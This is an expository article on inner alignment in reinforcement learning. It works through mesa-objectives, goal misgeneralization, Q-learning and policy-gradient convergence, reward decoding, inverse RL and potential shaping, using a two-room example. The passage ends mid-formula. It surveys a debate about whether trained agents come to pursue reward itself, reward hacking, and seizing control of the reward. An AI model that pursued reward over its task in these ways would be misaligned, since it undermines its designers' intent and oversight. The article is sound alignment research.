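# When a Learned Goal Provably Matches the Training Objective: Results for Restricted Settings

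## What would it mean for a learned goal to match a training objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring the actions it takes in an environment. A reward function gives each action a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total. If training goes well, the agent scores highly, but its goal may still differ from the reward function. So far, researchers can prove whether the two match only in simplified settings: environments small enough to fit in a table, rewards that an observer infers from behaviour, rewards built out of known features, and agents that receive their goal as an input. "Goal" and "match" have different meanings across these settings, so they need to be defined first.

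*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which training shapes a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. One of its examples is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, though the cap itself does no searching. A trained neural network can be like the cap, with habits that happen to score well. Or it can run its own search, generating possible plans, scoring them against some standard and acting on the highest-scoring one. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal standard the mesa-objective. The base objective is the standard by which training scores the network, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total of the training reward. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap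 between the two objectives. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective express what the designers want, and a perfect match between learned goal and training reward does not solve it.

Nothing in ordinary training forces the two objectives to be equal, because training picks a network by its output. Suppose, as Hubinger and colleagues do, that the network always computes the best policy (rule for acting) for its own mesa-objective. Write θ for the network's adjustable parameters, π for a policy, O for an objective and E for an expected value. Training then solves

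```
θ*  = argmax over θ of  E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
where π_θ = argmax over π of  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy it produces, so two networks with different mesa-objectives but the same policy on the training data get the same score. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and in the training mazes every door is red and nothing else is. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door. If the agent competently heads for the red object there, researchers now call this goal misgeneralization.

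In a second, less obvious example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight both press as often as they can, so selection on behaviour cannot separate them. Yet a person reading the training log could work out that the lamp earns the reward, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. So a proof that the data suffice to identify the reward does not show that the trained agent has it as a goal.

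Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that selecting agents for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with reward, so "training selected for reward" does not by itself imply "the agent is after reward". Turner confines the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which shift a policy directly towards actions that led to reward without building a model of the environment, and contrasts them with value iteration, which has a guarantee. Value iteration keeps a table with one value per state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. Once the values settle, the policy that follows them is optimal for the reward, however distant the reward was. Turner doubts that such theorems are relevant to real agents, because no sensible agent would try everything the theorems require it to try. This objection is to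 the assumptions, so the theorems still hold wherever the assumptions do. There is little to replace them in the general case. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, notes that trained agents often do not adopt the training reward as their effective utility, and lists a theory that could predict what they do adopt among the advances still needed.

### An environment with two rooms

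*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) follows the convention of separating the environment from the reward, which makes it possible to compare two reward functions in the same environment. An environment has states, actions, dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, though Brown and colleagues define it on states alone. Environment and reward together form a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

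The smallest useful environment has two states, Left and Right, which we can picture as rooms. There are two actions, stay and move, and they always work. The discount factor is 0.5. The training reward is 1 for staying in Right and 0 for everything else, so moving into or out of Right earns nothing.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each discounted by how late it comes:

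```
return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …
```

At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that an agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the next reward, and that as γ approaches 1, the agent weighs the distant future almost as much as the present.

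The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. A finite environment always has at least one. There may be several, but Farahmand (2025) observes in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that they all have the same values, since each must be at least as good as the others in every state.

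To find the optimal values one uses the Bellman optimality equation: the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In the two rooms this gives

```
V(Right) = max( 1 + 0.5·V(Right),  0 + 0.5·V(Left)  )
V(Left)  = max( 0 + 0.5·V(Left),   0 + 0.5·V(Right) )
```

where the first entry in each bracket is for staying and the second for moving. Guess that staying is best in Right. Then V(Right) = 1 + 0.5·V(Right), so V(Right) = 2. From Left, moving is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Staying in Left for ever is worth 0, and staying for a while only delays the same reward, so V(Left) = 1. The guess holds up, because leaving Right is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, well short of 2. Sutton and Barto note that the equations have exactly one solution in a finite environment, so there is no other to look for. The optimal Q-values are:

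| State | stay | move |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 for staying in Left is the value of staying there for one step and then acting optimally. Neither row has a tie, so the only optimal policy is to move out of Left and stay in Right.

Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the return the agent gets. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that minimising regret is the same task as maximising return. Regret is more convenient for judging how far an agent falls short, because an optimal agent always has zero regret. An agent that always stays where it is gets a return of 2 from Right and 0 from Left. Its regret is 0 in Right and 1 in Left, where the best achievable return is 1.

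### Where would the goal be?

Sutton and Barto define the agent's goal as maximising cumulative reward. By this definition, every agent has the training reward as its goal, so there is nothing to check. Testing whether a learned goal matches the training objective requires another way to identify the goal. Researchers have looked for it in the numbers the agent stores, its behaviour, its input, and an internal search.

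The simplest case is a tabular agent, which stores a separate number for each entry. Such an agent can finish training in the two rooms with the four Q-values above. Hubinger and colleagues remark that a tabular model will never be a mesa-optimizer, since it learns the output for every input independently. It has no inner search that could pursue a different aim, and its stored numbers can be compared directly with the training reward. But the numbers in this table are values, so the entry for moving out of Left is 1 although that step earns 0. Other agents store estimates of the rewards themselves. The results on tabular reinforcement learning concern stored numbers, and it matters whether those numbers are values or reward estimates.

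An observer can also ignore the memory and look only at the agent's behaviour. The implied reward is a reward function under which the observed policy would be optimal. Hubinger and colleagues call it the behavioural objective and define it as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning (the inference of rewards from behaviour) would recover. Arguably every system has one. A reward of 1 for doing what a bottle cap in fact does and 0 for anything else fits the cap perfectly, but it is uninformative. Theorems about how much behaviour reveals, and about carrying a recovered reward into a new environment, concern implied rewards. The theorems about rewards that are linear in known features mostly do too, although some of the tests that Brown and colleagues propose query the agent's reward function directly.

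Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that attributing goals this way depends on choices the observer makes. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a mouse in a maze is after cheese. If the maze has no cheese, every route is as good as every other, so a mouse wandering at random fits the goal of getting cheese perfectly well. It is also unclear how specific the goal should be, since it could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This seems to describe the provable results fairly rather than refute them. A theorem starts from a fixed list of states, actions and candidate rewards, which settles how specific the goal is. Its conclusion holds relative to that list, and someone who divided the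 same maze into different states might get a different answer.

In some systems the goal is an input. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of what to achieve along with the state, and a separate body of theorems addresses whether it achieves whatever goal it receives. Even then, the supplied goal need not be the only thing steering the agent's behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a text map of a grid and instructed it to reach a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Non-optimal moves were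 rare, so the effect is small.

That leaves the mesa-objective, the standard an internal search uses to score plans. Whether an agent has one depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that decode information from a network's internal activations, and recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the goal's location, along with some of the agent's upcoming moves. This is evidence that the network represents a goal and a plan, but it does not show that the network searches among plans and scores them. Results are easier to prove when designers build the search by hand and train only the reward model it uses. The reward model is then the search's objective, and training selects it for accurate predictions, even where a wrong prediction would have led to a good policy. But Hubinger and colleagues caution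 that the training data do not fully determine the reward model's predictions in situations the data don't cover. Questions about unfamiliar situations and about neural networks depend largely on the mesa-objective, and there are few theorems about it.

The four can differ within a single agent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist, so it cleans well. A reward for clean floors explains its behaviour during training, but nothing inside the robot corresponds to that reward, and the robot would stop cleaning if it corrected its mistake. The general difficulty, as Levine describes it, is that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a world model and a goal.

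### How close is close enough?

Suppose one of these approaches has produced a learned reward, R′, and we want to compare it with the training reward, R. The strictest standard is equality, which requires R′ and R to assign the same number to every action in every state, but almost no purpose requires such a close match.

A more sensible standard is equality up to a named list of harmless changes. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change any decision. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward doesn't either, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. If the two-room reward is multiplied by 10 and then increased by 3, staying in Right earns 13 and everything else earns 3. The optimal values become 16 in Left and 26 in Right, and the best actions stay the same. Potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state to the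 reward and subtracts the potential of the current state, also belongs on the list. The changes have to be named because one that is harmless in one setting can do damage in another. Farahmand describes an undiscounted task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, with a reward of −1 for every step before that. Adding 1 to every reward removes the penalty for delay, so the agent earns 0 along the way and 1 at the goal, however long it takes.

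One can also drop the comparison of numbers and compare what the two rewards recommend. Write OPT(R) for the set of all policies that are optimal for R in the given environment. Brown and colleagues, whose R belongs to a human and R′ to a robot, show that a robot which acts optimally for R′ is exactly aligned with the human if

```
OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)
```

In words, every policy that is optimal for the learned reward R′ is also optimal for the training reward R. The direction of the inclusion matters because the reverse, OPT(R) ⊆ OPT(R′), holds for any R when R′ is 0 everywhere. All policies then earn the same reward under R′, so all of them are optimal. But an agent with the all-zero reward has no reason to act well by R. In the two rooms, it might move back and forth at every step and earn a return of 0. The same is true of the mouse without cheese, which has no reason to act well by R either.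 Brown and colleagues therefore distinguish the rewards consistent with a policy, which always include the all-zero reward, from the smaller set of aligned rewards.

The same problem arises in less degenerate cases. Suppose R′ agrees with the training reward R except that it also gives 0.5 for staying in Left. Staying in Left for ever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, the same as moving to Right. An agent that optimises R′ may move to Right, which is also optimal under R, or it may stay in Left and get no training reward. If the bonus is 0.4 instead, staying in Left for ever is worth 0.8 and moving is still worth 1, so the only optimal policy is to move to Right, as it is under R. This last reward passes the inclusion test even though no scaling, constant or potential shaping turns it into R, so the test is much looser than equality up to these harmless changes.

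The loosest standard allows some loss. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-value aligned if its regret is at most ε in every state. This applies to a policy directly, so it needs no learned reward at all, and it suits agents that make mistakes. An agent in the two rooms that takes the right action nine times in ten has values of 0.81 in Left and 1.71 in Right. Its regrets are 0.19 and 0.29, so it passes at ε = 0.3 and fails at ε = 0.2. If one does have a learned reward, one can require the bound of every policy that is optimal for it, and at ε = 0 that requirement is the same as the inclusion above. Applied to the rewards considered so far, the standards come out like this, with the last column giving the largest regret, in any state, that an agent could incur while acting optimally for the learned reward:

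| Learned reward | Equal to R | Equal up to harmless changes | OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × R + 3 | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| R, plus 0.4 for staying in Left | no | no | yes | 0 |
| R, plus 0.5 for staying in Left | no | no | no | 1 |
| zero everywhere | no | no | no | 2 |

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the returns. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so a regret of 0.3 is 15% of the maximum at γ = 0.5 and 0.3% at γ = 0.99.

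It also matters whether the bound covers every state or only an average. Training usually maximises expected return over the starting states it uses, which controls only average regret. If the agent that always stays put starts in Right 99 times out of 100, its average regret is 0.01, but in Left it still forgoes everything it could gain. Sutton and Barto give the real example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played with exceptional skill but may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, ones that never came up in games against experts.

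## When does tabular reinforcement learning store the reward it was trained on?

Three standard kinds of tabular learner can learn to act optimally in the two rooms, but each stores something different in its table, and only one stores the reward.

A model-based learner keeps the average reward it has received for each action in each state, together with counts of which states came next, and plans with these estimates. A Q-learner estimates the Q-values directly and keeps no record of individual rewards or transitions. A policy-gradient learner keeps a preference for each action, which determines how often it takes that action, and shifts the preferences in whichever direction raises the expected return. After long training in the two rooms, the tables contain:

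| State and action | Training reward | Model-based: average reward | Q-learner: value | Policy gradient: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | falling without limit |
| Left, move | 0 | 0 | 1 | rising without limit |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | rising without limit |
| Right, move | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | falling without limit |

A model-based learner's reward estimate approaches the training reward because the average of n noisy rewards approaches the true mean, with a typical error proportional to 1/√n. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) reports that planning on an estimated model needs about as few samples as any algorithm could. The algorithm with the paper's strongest guarantee starts from a known reward function and adds a tiny random amount to every reward before planning. It therefore plans for a reward slightly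 different from the training reward, but with high probability its return is still within ε of the optimum.

### How Q-learning finds the values

When a Q-learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry of its table:

```
Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·[ r + γ·max_b Q(s′,b) ]
```

The bracket is the target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the target. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with probability 1 every entry converges to the optimal Q-value if

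- there are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry;
- the dynamics and the mean rewards stay fixed and depend only on the current state and action;
- the rewards have a bound and γ is below 1;
- the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

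The steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the last condition, because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 0.64. The steps 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so half of the entry's initial value would remain in it forever even if the target never changed. A constant step of 0.1 also fails the condition, because its squares add up to infinity and random rewards keep the entry fluctuating.

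The usual explanation of why the values converge starts with an idealised update, in which the agent knows the dynamics and replaces every entry at once with r(s,a) + γ·E[max_b Q(s′,b)]. The next step is to apply this update to any two tables whose entries differ by at most d.

1. In every state, the largest entries of the two tables differ by at most d, since the best action in one table is worth at most d less in the other.
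2. Averaging over the possible next states cannot widen that gap, because the dynamics are the same for both tables.
3. The update multiplies the gap by γ and adds the same reward on both sides, so the new entries differ by at most γ·d.
4. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the update leaves them unchanged. If one of the two tables holds the optimal values, the largest error in the other therefore shrinks by a factor of at least γ with every sweep.

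When the values in the two rooms start at zero, the largest error halves from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25. Q-learning approaches the same values less directly, because it computes each target from a single experience. That target equals the idealised target plus noise that averages to zero. The shrinking steps average out the noise, and the endless visits ensure that every entry keeps being updated.

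Watkins and Dayan's own proof takes a different approach, which also explains what the Q-table represents before it converges. The proof can be pictured as a game played with a deck of cards, with one card for each training step, stacked in order above a bottom card that holds the initial table. To play action a in state s, a player searches down the deck for a card that records the same action in the same state, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial Q-value and stops. Throughout training, the Q-table holds the exact optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game's dynamics and mean rewards approach those of the real environment, and so do its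 optimal values. Until then, the arbitrary numbers in the initial table act as if they were rewards.

### Recovering the reward from the values

The Q-table contains values, but the Bellman equation also runs backwards:

```
r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

Left,  stay:   0.5 − 0.5·1 = 0
Left,  move:   1   − 0.5·2 = 0
Right, stay:   2   − 0.5·2 = 1
Right, move:   0.5 − 0.5·1 = 0
```

The calculation recovers all four training rewards exactly, so a fully trained Q-learner meets the strictest standard of matching, which is equality. However, the calculation requires the dynamics and the discount factor, which the table doesn't contain. Someone who wrongly assumed γ = 0.9 would get −0.4, −0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, and would conclude that the agent is averse to entering Right.

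The formula also recovers only the expected reward of each state-action pair. A reward that is always 1 and a reward that is 0 or 2 with equal probability produce the same Q-values. If the reward depends on the next state, the formula recovers only its average over next states.

The formula works on any table. Given the dynamics and the discount, every table of numbers is the optimal Q-table for exactly one reward function, which we call the decoded reward. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry in its current state acts optimally for its decoded reward, even if the entries are random. Training determines how close the decoded reward is to the training reward.

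If every entry is within ε of its correct value, the decoded reward is within (1 + γ)·ε of the training reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, so an error of 1 is only 1% of the largest possible value. But the decoded reward could then be off by 1.99, more than the whole range of possible rewards. Q-learning is also slow to reach a given accuracy when γ is close to 1. According to Chi and colleagues, the number of samples it needs grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1 − γ)³ for the model-based method.

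### When an assumption fails

Decoding the learned Q-table shows what each of Watkins and Dayan's assumptions contributes. The cases in the table below all start from a Q-table of zeros and break one assumption at a time. Where two actions tie, the regret is for an agent that picks the worse one.

| Training | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay | Right, move | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
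| Complete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never moves out of Left | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops after one idealised sweep | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops after two idealised sweeps | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Rooms share their entries | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, training sometimes starts in Right, so the agent learns that staying there is worth 2. But it never tries moving out of Left, so that entry keeps its initial value of 0. Because Right is worth 2, a value of 0 for moving there implies a reward of −1 for the move, a penalty that was not in the training reward. The other three rewards decode correctly, even though the value of moving out of Right has fallen from 0.5 to 0. In general, the entries for visited pairs settle until they satisfy the Bellman equation, whatever the unvisited entries contain, so missing exploration can make many values wrong but corrupts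 the decoded rewards only for pairs the agent never tried.

If training stops after one sweep, the entries are 0, 0, 1 and 0, the same as the training rewards. But the agent uses them as values, and as values they are optimal for a reward of -0.5 for entering Right and +0.5 for staying there. Such an agent has no reason to leave Left. After the second sweep, every entry is too low by the same 0.5, so the decoded reward is the training reward minus 0.25 everywhere. This constant shift is harmless here, unlike the uneven errors after the first sweep.

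In the last row, the agent cannot tell the rooms apart, so one entry covers staying in either room and another covers moving. If training samples all four pairs equally often, the average reward for staying is 0.5, and the entries settle at 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving. The decoded reward for staying is then 0.5 in both rooms, so an agent that starts in Left stays there and gets no reward. If nine in ten samples of staying came from Right, the decoded reward for staying would be 0.9 in both rooms. When entries are shared, the stored reward therefore depends on how often training visits each state as well as on the training reward. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a look-up table, and neural networks share parameters on a far larger scale.

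### Why a policy-gradient table holds no reward

A tabular policy-gradient learner usually turns its preferences θ(s,a) into probabilities by the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). The slope of the expected return V with respect to one preference is

```
∂V/∂θ(s,a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a)
```

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s, π(a|s) is the current probability of the action, and A(s,a) is its advantage, meaning its Q-value minus the value of the state under the current policy. Training raises the preferences for actions that do better than the agent's present average.

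*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that this procedure brings the value of every state to its optimum. The theorem assumes exact slopes, a positive probability of starting in every state, and a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, which is 1/64 in the two rooms. It doesn't say how fast the values converge. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the constant multiplying 1/t can be enormous. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructed environments where convergence takes exponential time, even with exact slopes. A modified method, the natural policy gradient, avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, it gets within ε of the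 optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²·ε) steps, however many states there are. For ε = 0.01 in the two rooms, this bound is 800 steps.

In practice, learners estimate the slopes from samples, and the theory for this case is more recent. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites a proof that the tabular method converges with sampled rewards and any constant step size, but only in problems with a single state. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) gives explicit bounds on the number of samples needed in problems with many states by replacing the softmax rule with a different one.

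These theorems establish optimal behaviour, but the table that produces it doesn't contain the reward. An optimal policy in the two rooms takes one action with certainty. Softmax reaches certainty only when the gap between preferences is infinite, so the preferences never settle on numbers that one could decode. In each state, the advantages weighted by the action probabilities add up to zero, so training with exact gradients never changes the sum of a state's preferences. If they start at zero, the two preferences in each room stay equal and opposite, which leaves two free numbers, too few to represent four rewards. The training reward also has the same optimal policy as the reward from the first section that adds 0.4 for staying in Left, so training on either one pushes the preferences towards the same infinite limits. Partway through training, the sizes of the preferences do depend on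 the reward, but they also depend on the step size and the length of training.

With a bonus for randomness, the gaps between preferences settle at finite values. Chi and colleagues give the optimal policy for this case, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus and Q includes future bonuses. The gaps are therefore proportional to the differences between Q-values, which also helps anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour alone.

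### Do real agents meet the conditions?

Watkins and Dayan concede that visiting every state-action pair infinitely often is a strong condition, but they say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when transitions and rewards are random. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner doubts such theorems because of this condition. Turner's example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would end with a policy of travelling there and taking it. If convergence theorems described real learners, a learning algorithm could force anyone into addiction. Turner argues that people escape because they never try the drug, and that an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents "even in spirit".

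The argument can be reproduced in the two rooms by adding a third action in Left, a button that gives a reward of 3 and leaves the agent where it is. A Q-learner that explores everything learns that pressing the button forever has a value of 6, and it will leave Right to do so. A Q-learner that never presses the button keeps a 0 in that entry, moves to Right and stays there. The reward decoded from its table for pressing is −0.5, not 3. If the task is to stay in Right and the button is a way of getting reward without doing the task, only the first agent is what Turner calls a reward optimizer.

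"Even in spirit" seems too strong for Q-tables, since the second agent has the right reward for everything it has tried, though the wrong one for the button. But Turner has non-tabular agents in mind, and the essay covers only model-free policy gradients, for which the mathematics supports the argument better. A policy-gradient agent stores no reward even in a table, where the theorem guarantees optimal behaviour. Poor exploration also hurts these methods badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe a corridor with a reward at the far end and four actions in each state, only one of which leads onwards. If the corridor has 602 states and the agent takes the right action less than a quarter of the time in each, their bound implies a slope below 10⁻⁷¹, too small for gradient ascent to make practical progress, although the policy falls short of the best return by about 75.

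Comments on Turner's essay dispute how much exploration is missing. Oliver Sourbut points out that reinforcement learning algorithms are largely meant to explore enough, and that simulations with resets come close to letting an agent try everything. An agent that can restart after a fatal mistake does not have to avoid it. Chi and colleagues also describe a family of algorithms that explore deliberately by adding a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. Daniel Filan adds that complicated training environments should reward the habit of trying new things.

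Paul Christiano goes further in his reply, arguing that once an agent understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will earn more reward than a policy of completing the task, so training should select for it. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion agreed perfectly in practice, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes answers that an agent might come to want task completion from early examples in which the two coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden comes closest to the crux by noting that Byrnes's account is plausible if reward and task completion differ only in exotic situations, such as seizing control of the reward, and much less so if small discrepancies are common. The agent could not avoid discrepancies that appear in every episode.

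Another objection is that restricting attention to model-free methods does not help. An answer posted under *when is reward ever the optimization target* compares two networks trained by the same policy-gradient method to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network that receives its past rewards as input, and trains while the reward switches back and forth, learns to change levers after a few failures without further training. The training method has no model of the levers, but the network it produces tracks the reward. If the state includes the last lever pulled and whether it gave a reward, a policy table can learn a simple version of this, repeating a rewarded choice and switching after a failure. The table still stores no reward, but its behaviour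 follows the reward when it moves, so even for tables, whether an agent stores its reward is a separate question from whether it pursues reward.

In the follow-up *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws the argument that agents know nothing about reward early in training, because language models have already read about it by then. Turner has come to consider reward optimisation more likely since 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test trained networks for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

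## How much of a reward function does behaviour reveal?

Many agents store no reward that anyone could decode, so an observer can often study only their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from that behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They intended the method for learning skills from experts and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

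Behaviour does not uniquely determine a reward function, even for an observer with unlimited data. Theorems about this problem usually assume that the observer already knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the exact policy, so more observations of the same kind could not resolve whatever remains unknown.

### Rewards that explain the same policy

An optimal agent in the two rooms moves out of Left and stays in Right. To find every reward that would explain this, start with what the policy is worth. From Right it is worth 2·R(Right, stay), and from Left it is worth R(Left, move) + R(Right, stay). The policy is optimal if the agent cannot gain by taking the other action in either room, which comes to

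```
R(Left, stay)  ≤  0.5·R(Left, move)  + 0.5·R(Right, stay)
R(Right, move) ≤  1.5·R(Right, stay) − 0.5·R(Left, move)
```

So an observer can pick any numbers at all for the two actions the agent takes, and then any sufficiently low numbers for the two it avoids. All of these rewards pass:

| Candidate reward | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay | Right, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
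| Ten times the training reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for ending a step in Left | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The constant reward fits the observed behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. The penalty is a more serious alternative because it describes a sensible but different goal, avoiding Left rather than seeking Right. The two goals produce the same behaviour when there are only two rooms, but they would no longer be equivalent if a third were added.

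Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, which selects the one that separates the observed policy from its alternatives by the widest margin. If the reward depends only on the room, both inequalities reduce to Right having at least as high a reward as Left. If the reward must also lie between 0 and 1, the rule gives 0 for Left and 1 for Right. That is close to the training reward, but the behaviour alone doesn't determine it. With a permitted range of −1 to 1, the same rule would give Left a reward of −1.

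### Potential shaping

Two of the changes on the first section's list, positive scaling and potential shaping, are harmless in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping while studying how designers can guide a learner with extra rewards. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the shaped reward is

```
R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
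```

With a potential of 0 for Left and 1 for Right, the two-room reward becomes

```
Left,  stay:   0 + 0.5·0 − 0 =  0
Left,  move:   0 + 0.5·1 − 0 =  0.5
Right, stay:   1 + 0.5·1 − 1 =  0.5
Right, move:   0 + 0.5·0 − 1 = −1
```

This looks like a different task. The agent now earns as much for entering Right as for staying there, and it pays for leaving. But the optimal policy is the same, for a reason that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out in one line of algebra. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute

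```
[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
```

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so the two cancel. After n steps only γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term goes to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers the return from a given starting state by Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the ranking of policies and the regret of each one stay the same.

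The two-room example confirms this. The values were 1 in Left and 2 in Right before shaping, and both should be 1 afterwards. In Right, staying is worth 0.5 + 0.5·1 = 1, and leaving is worth −1 + 0.5·1 = −0.5. In Left, moving is worth 0.5 + 0.5·1 = 1, and staying is worth 0.5.

Extra rewards that lack this form can change the best policy. If a designer adds a reward of 4 for entering Right and no penalty for leaving, the second inequality above fails, since 0 is more than 1.5 − 2, and the best policy is to keep entering and leaving Right. Potential shaping with a potential of 8 in Right adds the same reward for entering, but it subtracts 8 when the agent leaves and 4 for every step it stays.

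Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, only positive scaling and potential shaping are sure to preserve optimal policies. The bonus of 0.4 for staying in Left was harmless in the first section's example. But if the door out of Left opened on only half of attempts, heading for Right would be worth 0.67, less than the 0.8 from staying and collecting the bonus. In a single known environment, other changes can be safe too, such as replacing the training reward with the penalty for Left.

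### What a soft-optimal agent gives away

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more. The standard model is the soft-optimal policy, the one with a bonus for randomness from the previous section. The bonus is a weight λ times the entropy of the agent's choices, and the agent takes action a in state s with probability

```
π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )
```

where Q again includes future bonuses, and V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. With the training reward and λ = 0.587, the agent moves out of Left two times in three and stays in Right eleven times in twelve.

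Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that could lie behind such a policy. Take any policy π that gives each action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its values:

```
f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[ v(s′) ]
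```

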